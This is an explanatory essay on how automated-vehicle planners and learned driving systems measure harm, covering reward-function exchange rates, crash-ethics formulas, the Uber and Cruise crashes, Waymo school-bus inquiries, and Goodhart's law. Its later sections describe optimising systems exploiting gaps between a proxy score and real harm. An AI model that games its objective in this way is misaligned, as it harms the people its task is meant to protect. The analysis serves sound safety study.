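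Like the driver who agreed in advance, a user might tell her agent on Monday to block gambling sites for a month, even if she later asks it to stop. On Friday she asks it to unblock them, and it refuses. A rater who gave the refusal 0 for letting her intervene, and full marks for everything else, would score the agent 7.5. If it had unblocked the sites, it could have scored 10. Raters must record what the user authorised, so a careful rater might count Monday's instruction as part of the agent's authorisation, but the framework does not say which instruction should take precedence.

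Pallikala and Hariprasad have good reason to rely on control, because they want raters to judge observable behaviour. They have not yet applied the framework to real agents, and they say it would need revision if raters could not use its criteria consistently. But raters could all agree that an agent had asked for confirmation without considering whether the user was sober enough to give it.

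## What do automated vehicles' planners count as harm?

The planner in an automated vehicle is the software that decides where the car goes next. A typical planner predicts what would happen on each of several candidate paths, scores the predictions with a cost function and takes the path with the lowest total. The cost function usually represents harm as a penalty for collisions, which it adds to penalties for delay, discomfort and other things most people wouldn't call harm.

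The vehicle's sensors can miss things, and other people's actions are uncertain. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains that the planner therefore uses probabilities to choose the actions with the best expected result over a whole sequence of decisions. The collision penalty affects these choices throughout an ordinary drive, because almost every path carries a small chance of a crash.

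Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. These costs and probabilities are invented:

| Path | Delay | Discomfort | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Total if a collision costs 1,000 | Total if it costs 3,000 | Total if it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 6 | 0 | 0.01% | 6.1 | 6.3 | **7** |
| Pass with a wide gap | 1 | 2 | 0.05% | 3.5 | **4.5** | 8 |
| Pass with a narrow gap | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | **2** | 6 | 20 |

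The car squeezes past at the lowest penalty, gives the cyclist room at the middle one and waits at the highest.

### The price of a crash

Any finite penalty implies an exchange rate between crashes and progress. If a car earns a reward *r* for each kilometre and pays a penalty *c* for each collision, and it travels *d* kilometres per collision, its score between one collision and the next is *rd* − *c*. Standing still scores 0, so driving is better whenever:

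*d* > *c*/*r*

With a reward of *r* = 1 per kilometre and a penalty of *c* = 1,000 per crash, a car that crashes every 1,001 km scores better than one that stays parked. By Goodall's figures, a vehicle in the United States crashed about once every 160,000 miles (257,000 km) in 2009. The penalty would have to be about 257,000 for cars that crash more often than that to score worse than a parked car.

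In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for the exchange rates in published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error, guided by a reward function. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely had reward functions that allowed the comparison.

The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the car that crashes the higher score.

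The other two pass that test but set a very low standard. One belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It deducts a point for every second that passes, a tenth of a point for each acceleration, and 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) points for a collision at *v* metres per second. A successful 40-metre trip scores about −31, staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash, but its final result follows from −2,342.)

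Each successful trip is therefore 89 points better than staying parked, and each crash is 2,222 points worse. Driving breaks even at 25 successes per crash, or about one crash per kilometre. The other function, for crossing junctions, breaks even at about five successes per crash, or one crash every 110 metres.

Knox and colleagues compare these rates with police-reported crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

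### What those formulas treat as equal to a crash

The penalties look stranger when compared with what else would lower the score by the same amount. The table covers the learning systems LeTS-Drive and CIRL, the formula published with the CARLA driving simulator, and a planner that chooses manoeuvres in city traffic, all as Knox and colleagues describe them.

| Reward function | Penalty for a collision | Something else worth the same |
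|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.00002 for total damage | 0.02 mm of progress |
| CIRL | 100 for a vehicle or pedestrian, 50 for anything else | What the car earns in a sixth of a second at 60 km/h |
| City manoeuvres | 50 | Running out of time |
| LeTS-Drive | About 2,300 at walking pace | 39 minutes of delay |

LeTS-Drive assigns the same penalty to hitting a pedestrian as to hitting a stationary object at the same speed. If a pedestrian is in the lane and a bale of hay is on the verge, the collision penalty does not favor hitting the bale over the pedestrian.

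CIRL deducts fewer points for hitting the bale than for hitting the pedestrian, but it also deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the pavement. If the bale were on the pavement, the car would lose at least 150 points for hitting it and 100 for hitting the pedestrian. GenEth's rule also allowed a car to run somebody over to stay in its lane, although that rule came from an ethicist's judgments and engineers tuned CIRL's penalties.

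All nine functions score a completed trip above a crash, and a collision normally ends the trip, so the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. Their design therefore does not imply that the trained cars would aim at people. The functions' flaw is in how much risk they let the car take to make progress. They come from research prototypes, and one was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.

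Small penalties also have a practical justification. A learning car crashes a lot at first, so a realistic penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Most of the research teams had not thought of the penalties as measuring how bad a crash is. All eight that described their methods had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

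*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers still give too little attention to designing reward functions. It finds the same limits in the objective functions of conventional planners, which divide driving into separate modules.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and deaths are the only cost, the formula favours driving over parking for any car that travels more than 11.6 million km per death. According to Goodall's figures, American vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 105 million km in 2009, so the formula would still favour driving at about nine times that rate. Adding injuries and repairs would make it stricter. Even so,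 a designer who wants the car to be at least as safe as a human driver should probably make that a separate requirement rather than rely on the prices to ensure it.

### The cheaper car and the safer rider

Even a penalty of the right size doesn't determine whom the car should hit when it must hit someone. Goodall points out that a planner that measures harm by insurers' damage estimates will hit the less expensive of two cars. Those estimates are another bad proxy for harm, because a car's price is a very poor predictor of how badly a crash would hurt the people in it.

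Measuring injury instead creates a different problem, because the car would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, or the motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Goodall also cites crash data in which a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the other car, and a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that minimised expected deaths and could recognise faces would therefore steer towards young men.

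Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, compares this sort of crash optimisation to a targeting algorithm, whose target depends on whom the designer wants to protect. A car should hit the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle, if it puts its own occupants first, but a large Volvo if it puts other people first, even though the Volvo's owner may have bought it to keep a family safe. Lin adds that drivers might then avoid safe cars and riders might stop wearing helmets. A planner that scores one crash at a time would not count the injuries resulting from those choices.

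Better measurement would fix the case of the cheaper car but not the case of the helmet. The helmeted rider would suffer less, so the injury score is correct, and the objection is that choosing to hit that rider is unfair. The simplest fix is to stop the planner from taking helmets into account. This would lead to some additional deaths if such choices were common, but they are presumably very rare, and a policy that discouraged people from wearing helmets could easily lead to more.

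Roff thinks that dilemmas like these distract from the real ethical problems, since they assume a single decision with known outcomes. She would rather people examined the objectives that engineers give the system. But even if no car ever faces the helmet dilemma, the objective behind it could affect everyday driving. If a helmet halves a rider's expected injury in a collision, a planner that minimises expected injury will accept twice the chance of hitting that rider to save the same amount of time, so it could routinely give helmeted riders less room.

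### Scoring injuries and ranking people

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a method called Ethical Valence Theory for crashes that the car cannot avoid. Each road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a "valence", a rank for how much society wants the car to protect that kind of person. The formula for harm is:

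*h* = *k* · |*v*₂ − *v*₁|, where *k* = 1/(1 − *p*)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the person's velocities before and after the collision, and *p* is the probability of a serious injury, given the colliding parties' difference in velocity just before impact. The planner averages *h* over the places where the car might end up. It then applies a "moral profile", a rule for trading the passengers' safety against everyone else's.

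In their simulation, the car must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence.

| Profile | Rule | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Protect the person with the highest valence, unless this puts the passengers at severe risk | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Protect the passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

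At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car runs over the pedestrian and the "egoistic" car drives its own passengers into a wall. The program is working as intended, because each profile stops protecting the party it favours when doing so becomes too dangerous for the other party. But an owner who chose the "altruistic" profile for its name would get the opposite behaviour in the worst crashes.

The injury scores are also rough. At the higher speed, the pedestrian scores 15.7 if the car hits them and the passengers score 15.8 if it hits the wall, even though the passengers are protected by the car body and seat belts. Evans and colleagues call their estimate of vulnerability imperfect and list several gaps, including the effect of a pedestrian's age. The method counts only physical injury to people, so damage to the wall and a near miss that terrifies somebody both score 0.

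They defend the approach as a flexible tool, not a final answer. Harm is only one of its inputs, and the public can help choose the valences and profiles. But their example ranks people partly by age, and they acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission ruled out such distinctions. Designers could instead rank only types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians, by vulnerability.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, extend the weights to ordinary driving. The original planner had given every collision the same fixed cost, whoever was involved. The new version multiplies both that cost and the cost of driving close to someone by a weight for the road user concerned. For unavoidable crashes, they offer three ways of combining people's expected harms, each loosely based on a moral theory:

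1. The utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum, Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.
2. The contractarian rule reduces the largest expected harm, as long as everybody else's stays below a danger threshold. The car must also obey the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in the situation.
3. The egalitarian rule minimises Σ *w*ᵢ · var · *h*ᵢ, where "var" is a variance that makes unequal harms more costly.

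Suppose one path would cause a harm of 9 to one person and none to another, while a second path would cause a harm of 5 to each. With equal weights, a vehicle following the utilitarian rule takes the first path, because the total harm is 9 rather than 10. A vehicle following the contractarian rule takes the second if a harm of 5 is below the threshold.

The egalitarian rule also takes the second path. It multiplies the total harm by the variance, so if the variance measures how unequally the harm falls on the two people, the score is zero whenever they suffer equally. The rule would then take the second path even if the harm to each person were 50. Adding a penalty for inequality to the total harm would avoid this problem.

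### Weights from a questionnaire

One way to choose the weights is to ask people. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, start from a "goal function" that adds up weighted attributes of an outcome:

*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ(*x*))

Each *A* is an attribute of the outcome *x*, such as physical harm. The function *u* turns the attribute into a score, and *w* is its weight. The attributes cover more than those in most planners, including psychological harm, the legality of the car's action and damage to the car. One hundred people, all under 35 and recruited on a campus, rated how relevant each attribute was in a series of traffic scenarios, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely").

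| Attribute | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may need to change with the situation. They were testing a method for finding attributes and did not turn these ratings into weights. If a designer did, and scored both an injury and serious damage to the car as 1, the car would risk up to a 43% chance of injuring a pedestrian to avoid certain damage to itself, even with the life-or-death weights. That would misread the ratings, because people can rate damage to a car as slightly relevant without thinking it almost half as bad as an injury.

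Changing the weights with the situation also has a drawback. In ordinary driving, the planner weights damage to the car almost as heavily as physical harm, even though the speeds and following distances it chooses then largely determine whether an emergency happens at all. By the time a crash is likely and physical harm gets its proper weight, the planner has already made those choices.

About half the participants thought the original list was incomplete, and their suggestions led Gros and colleagues to add energy efficiency and "environmental harm", which covers animals, nature and other people's property. Some reasoned that the grief of a victim's family counts as psychological harm. This is sensible, but a car that acted on it would protect a parent before someone who lived alone.

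### Following rules instead of calculating harm

Some engineers would rather set driving rules than score injuries. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets distances that a car must keep from others. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a Stanford HAI interview with the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, describes it as an attempt to write rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

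A simple rule of this kind for following another car comes from the physics of braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *d* is the minimum gap, *v* is the car's speed, *t* is its response time and *b* is how hard it can brake. The car in front travels at *u* and can brake at *B*. If both cars are doing 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the one in front at 8, the gap must be at least 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 metres.

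The formula contains no term for harm, so it requires the same gap behind an empty lorry as behind a motorcyclist. The designer still trades safety against traffic flow when choosing how hard to assume the car in front can brake, but doesn't write down a penalty for either. If the designer assumes that it will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 27 metres. More cars then fit on the road, but the following car may hit anyone who brakes harder.

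According to Gerdes, manufacturers say they are programming cars to be safe, not solving trolley problems. He thinks that is fair, but so is asking what the car would do when a collision is unavoidable. It will do something, even if its behaviour only results from rules written for other purposes.

His own answer, developed with Ford, comes from traffic law and the way courts interpret it. Drivers owe a duty of care to other road users. They must follow traffic laws except when breaking one is necessary to avoid a collision, and even then they must not violate their duty to anyone else. If a cyclist swerves in front of the automated car, the car may cross a double yellow line into an empty lane, but it may not swerve into an oncoming car that is obeying the law. If it cannot avoid the cyclist without involving somebody else, it does everything physically possible to avoid the collision within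 those limits.

This handles the earlier scenes well. The car changes lanes to avoid a child in the road when the next lane is clear, because its duty to the child outweighs the lane marking. It can also hit the bale of hay to avoid the pedestrian, because hitting hay breaches no duty of care. And it does not swerve into the helmeted motorcyclist who is riding lawfully in the next lane.

The approach is less convincing when the harms are very unequal. Suppose the car can save the cyclist only by scraping the side of a lawfully driven van at low speed. Under Gerdes's principle as he states it, the car may not scrape the van, even if the cyclist will probably die. He replies that a car cannot know how a collision will turn out, and that calculating whom to injure is "not only ethically dubious, but practically impossible". That is a good argument against comparing two serious crashes, but it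 is weak when the choice is between scraping a door and running someone over. A rule could allow the scrape without allowing the car to trade one life for another.

The principle also gives less guidance when nobody is at fault. Gerdes mentions mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes as possible causes of collisions, but his method is to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, and in these cases there may be no such person. In everyday driving, the duty of care becomes rules such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Somebody must still turn "reasonable" into a number, which again means deciding how much safety to trade for progress.

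### What companies disclose

The formulas above come from published research, and a company's planner may work quite differently. Ford has a policy of always following the law, and Gerdes said in 2023 that the company was using his group's work to develop requirements for automated vehicles. He also said that manufacturers in general had rejected the utilitarian approach. Statements of principle like these don't give the weights or safety margins that a car uses.

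Regulators instead collect data on how the cars perform. California requires companies to report each collision and how far their test cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that the distance between disengagements doesn't account for how difficult the driving was or how bad the outcome would have been. A cautious safety driver can also make a car's disengagement figure look worse and its collision record look better. A company can report both accurately without revealing how its planner weighs the risk of hitting somebody against other goals.

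Some learned systems have no such figure. An end-to-end system goes directly from sensor readings to steering and speed. The racing game's reward function, one of the nine, trained such a system by rewarding speed along the track and, in most versions, penalising distance from the centre. It had no term for collisions, so the car learned to avoid them only because crashing slowed it down or ended the run.

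A system that learns by imitation may have no reward function at all. ALVINN, an early project at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer after watching a human driver for two minutes. Such a system learns to avoid harm only by copying people who were avoiding it. Goodall warns that it may copy what drivers do, such as pushing another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, instead of what they believe is right. He also worries that a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its cars' passengers inside a neural network, and that the bias might be detectable only from long-term crash statistics.

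## Have narrow definitions of safety contributed to injuries on real roads?

Companies publish little about how their software weighs harm, but investigators can examine the logs after a serious crash. For a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a severe injury in San Francisco in 2023, they used the logs to reconstruct the software's decisions to within fractions of a second.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and doesn't assign blame. The following timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System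 and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
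| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and its "goal", meaning what that type of object usually does. The usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her as a new object after each reclassification, and usually as a stationary one.

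The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured speed and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

The NTSB gives two explanations for that failure. The first is that the system's design did not account for jaywalkers. The second is that, although the system could identify pedestrians, identifying objects is hard for any automated car. If the second explanation is right, programming the software to assign pedestrians a goal of crossing mid-block would not have saved her by itself, because the software would still have classified her as a bicycle.

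The delay in braking came from how Uber's engineers defined an emergency. They defined it as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the car suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

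The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the pause used up almost all the remaining time. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's rule treated a collision as something that either happens or doesn't, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slow one. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 metres left. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given an impact speed of √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 m/s, which is 18 mph. The real car could not have slowed that much, because a limit on how quickly braking could build up meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, but even partial braking would have reduced the impact speed.

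The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not a definition of safety, as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

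Some of Uber's other decisions made things worse. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber also knew about jaywalkers, whom its operators met on the road and trained to handle, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Still, the NTSB concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, kept the past positions of reclassified objects and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Since Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much the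 new goal contributed. The old definitions seem to have left out two safeguards in a system that generally had too few.

### San Francisco, 2023

When a part fails or after a crash, an automated car should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which could be a stop at the roadside or, if the car can't get that far, in its lane. The name suggests more safety than the definition requires. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard definition, from the engineering body SAE, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Other stops might be safer, and SAE says its document is not meant to serve as a safety standard.

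On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman about six metres along a street while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) gave California's regulators a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The woman had walked across the Cruise car's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

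| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
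| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with the woman underneath |

Exponent thinks the car might not have been able to avoid its first impact with the pedestrian. To miss her completely, it would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of the car because it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, having predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to stop.

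Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to the impact based on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the collision, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar (laser) sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

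The car was already in the outermost lane, but it moved anyway because the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. It reached 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath and her legs in view of one of its cameras the whole time. It might have continued for up to 30 metres if her body had not interfered with its wheels.

Exponent identified the car's mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. It did not blame the definition of a minimal risk condition, but its scope did not include a review of Cruise's overall safety systems. Cruise also treated the problem as a fault in collision detection. On this view, the rule was sound, but the software applied the wrong part of it.

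Koopman blames the rule, and he seems right to. Cruise's software treated anything the car hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it should have assumed the car had just struck a person. Yet its prescribed response was to drive on a twentieth of a second after stopping. Even if the impact had been to the side, the person might have fallen under a rear wheel. Exponent itself says that an alert human driver would have investigated before moving.

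Koopman thinks the car should have waited for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact but found it already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic. That is speculation, but Cruise's recall report does describe the manoeuvre as a way to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks traffic and can cause another crash, so pulling over is often sensible. But it is dangerous when somebody is under the car, and a definition of safety based on the risk of another crash omits the danger to that person.

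Cruise's conduct after the crash was a separate failure and could not have caused the woman's injuries. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to show officials a video without describing what was in it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but it interviewed only Cruise's people. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

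### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen cite the San Francisco crash as one of many problems that the industry's definitions of safety handle badly. Most of the others involve no injury. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Robotaxis have also dragged downed power lines along a street, and one got stuck in wet concrete.

A robotaxi that stops when it can't handle a situation reduces its own chance of crashing, but it may also block a fire engine. Under ISO 26262, a hazard arises from a malfunction, which means a failure or behaviour that the designers did not intend. A car that stops as intended has not malfunctioned, so the danger to the people waiting for the fire engine falls outside the definition. No one definitively showed that any of the San Francisco incidents had harmed anybody, though it would be hard to prove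 that a patient died because an ambulance was a minute late.

Koopman and Widen propose that a system should count as acceptably safe only if it satisfies a set of constraints, usually including a limit on overall risk. Other constraints could restrict who bears the risk or require the car to obey traffic law, and the definition of a loss would include harm to society at large. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if its software calculates that a collision is unlikely.

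They illustrate the need for this with a hypothetical technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If there were 100 deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the technology would reduce the total to 50, but 40 of those would be pedestrians. People in cars would be much safer, while people on foot would be in more danger. A limit on pedestrian deaths would rule this out, but a limit on total deaths would not.

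Constraints can conflict, though, as the San Francisco crash shows. When firefighters arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was so they could free the woman. A car that followed the rule about fire engines without exception would have driven off. Somebody has to decide which constraint takes priority, which is the same kind of judgment as choosing a weight in a cost function.

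A safety constraint also has to rely on something the car can measure. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a crash until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath. But the tracking software that wrongly placed the woman beside the car might also have reported that it had located her exactly. A cruder rule would be more reliable. After hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car would stay still until a human had looked. This rule depends only on detecting the collision, which Cruise's car did correctly. A car would sometimes block a lane because it had hit a bin, but that seems acceptable.

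### The case for counting injuries

The main alternative is to ask whether automated cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. The industry calls this "positive risk balance", and Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise both used it as their main public argument for safety.

It is a good argument because injuries are what most people care about, and a constraint that keeps a safer car off the road can lead to deaths. If robotaxis prevented ten deaths in crashes for every one they caused by delaying an ambulance, banning them for the delays would increase total deaths. Lists of alarming incidents also lack a comparison with human drivers, who block fire engines too. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make every type of mistake on their list. The San Francisco accident began when a human driver hit a pedestrian and drove away.

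A low injury rate is hard to establish, particularly for a small fleet. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. That range is too wide to give much support to a claim that the rate is low or high.

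Cruise estimated that the fault in its software could cause another collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Goodall's figures for 2009, American vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 65 million miles. A defect that caused collisions as rarely as human drivers have fatal crashes would therefore probably not show up in five million miles of driving.

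It also matters which human drivers robotaxis are compared with. A national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and country roads, whereas a robotaxi may drive mostly on slow city streets. Koopman and Widen add that passengers who switch from trains and buses would be giving up a form of transport much safer than a car. Robotaxis could therefore increase the number of people killed even if they were exactly as safe as human drivers.

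With enough miles and a fair comparison, an injury rate could show that a fleet prevents more harm than it causes. Koopman and Widen's approach allows for that evidence, because it could require a car both to have a lower injury rate than human drivers and to stay out of the way of ambulances. They reject treating the lower injury rate as an excuse for getting in the way of ambulances.

### What crash counts miss

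Under Standing General Order 2021-01, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has collected crash reports from companies that operate automated cars. Cruise sent NHTSA reports one, ten and thirty days after the San Francisco crash. According to Koopman, the first two left out the dragging. A crash count would have included one crash whether or not the reports mentioned the dragging, although the car had injured the woman in two separate movements.

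The regulator learns of near misses by other routes, if at all. When NHTSA investigated Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians in 2023, it had two crash reports filed under the order and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a more recent example. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées …*.

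Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its …*. A crash count would therefore record the 25 illegal school-bus passes as zero, which is weak evidence of safety. If, hypothetically, one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, there would be a 99.75% chance of no collision in 25 passes. The danger is real, since Koopman and Widen's list includes a case in which a car using driving automation hit and injured a child who had gotten off a school bus.

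Waymo said that it had finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025. According to an NHTSA filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents identified in the agency's earlier investigation happened after that date. In a new inquiry, NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not reached a finding, so it is too early to blame a narrow definition of safety. The cars may have failed to recognise the buses' signals, or recognised them and responded wrongly.

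Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

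## Why can a small gap in a definition become a large one when a system optimises?

A crash count describes fairly well how a fleet has driven, but it is a much worse guide to how the cars should drive. If engineers tuned the software only to reduce crashes, illegally passing a school bus would not affect the score until a car hit a child.

Measuring harm by vehicle damage has the same problem. An insurer could sort last year's crashes by repair bill and get the injuries in roughly the right order, but a planner that minimises repair bills will favour hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall, because the pedestrian does less damage to the car. A system that optimises searches for better scores, and it can get them by finding cases where the score is a poor measure of harm.

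### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

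In the "regressional" variant of Goodhart's law, the option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high by chance. Suppose the true safety of a car's possible paths and the errors in its estimates follow independent normal distributions with the same spread. A path that scores 10 points above average will then be, on average, only 5 points safer than the average path. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a designer can discount high scores. But halving every score leaves the same path on top, so discounting changes the choice only if some estimates are less reliable than others.

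The "extremal" variant occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Leaving a bigger gap behind the car in front prevents injuries within the range drivers normally use, but a car that maximised its gap would stop on the motorway, where other cars could hit it.

In the "causal" variant, someone changes the measured quantity without changing what it was meant to represent. For example, a manufacturer could cut repair bills by fitting tougher bumpers, which would not make pedestrians' legs any safer.

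The "adversarial" variant involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from over-optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Over-optimising may be useless, but it can be harmful if the gap is occasionally enormous. Repair bills seem to carry this risk, because they are a tolerable guide to the harm done in most crashes but a terrible one in the few that involve a pedestrian.

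### Ten units of caution

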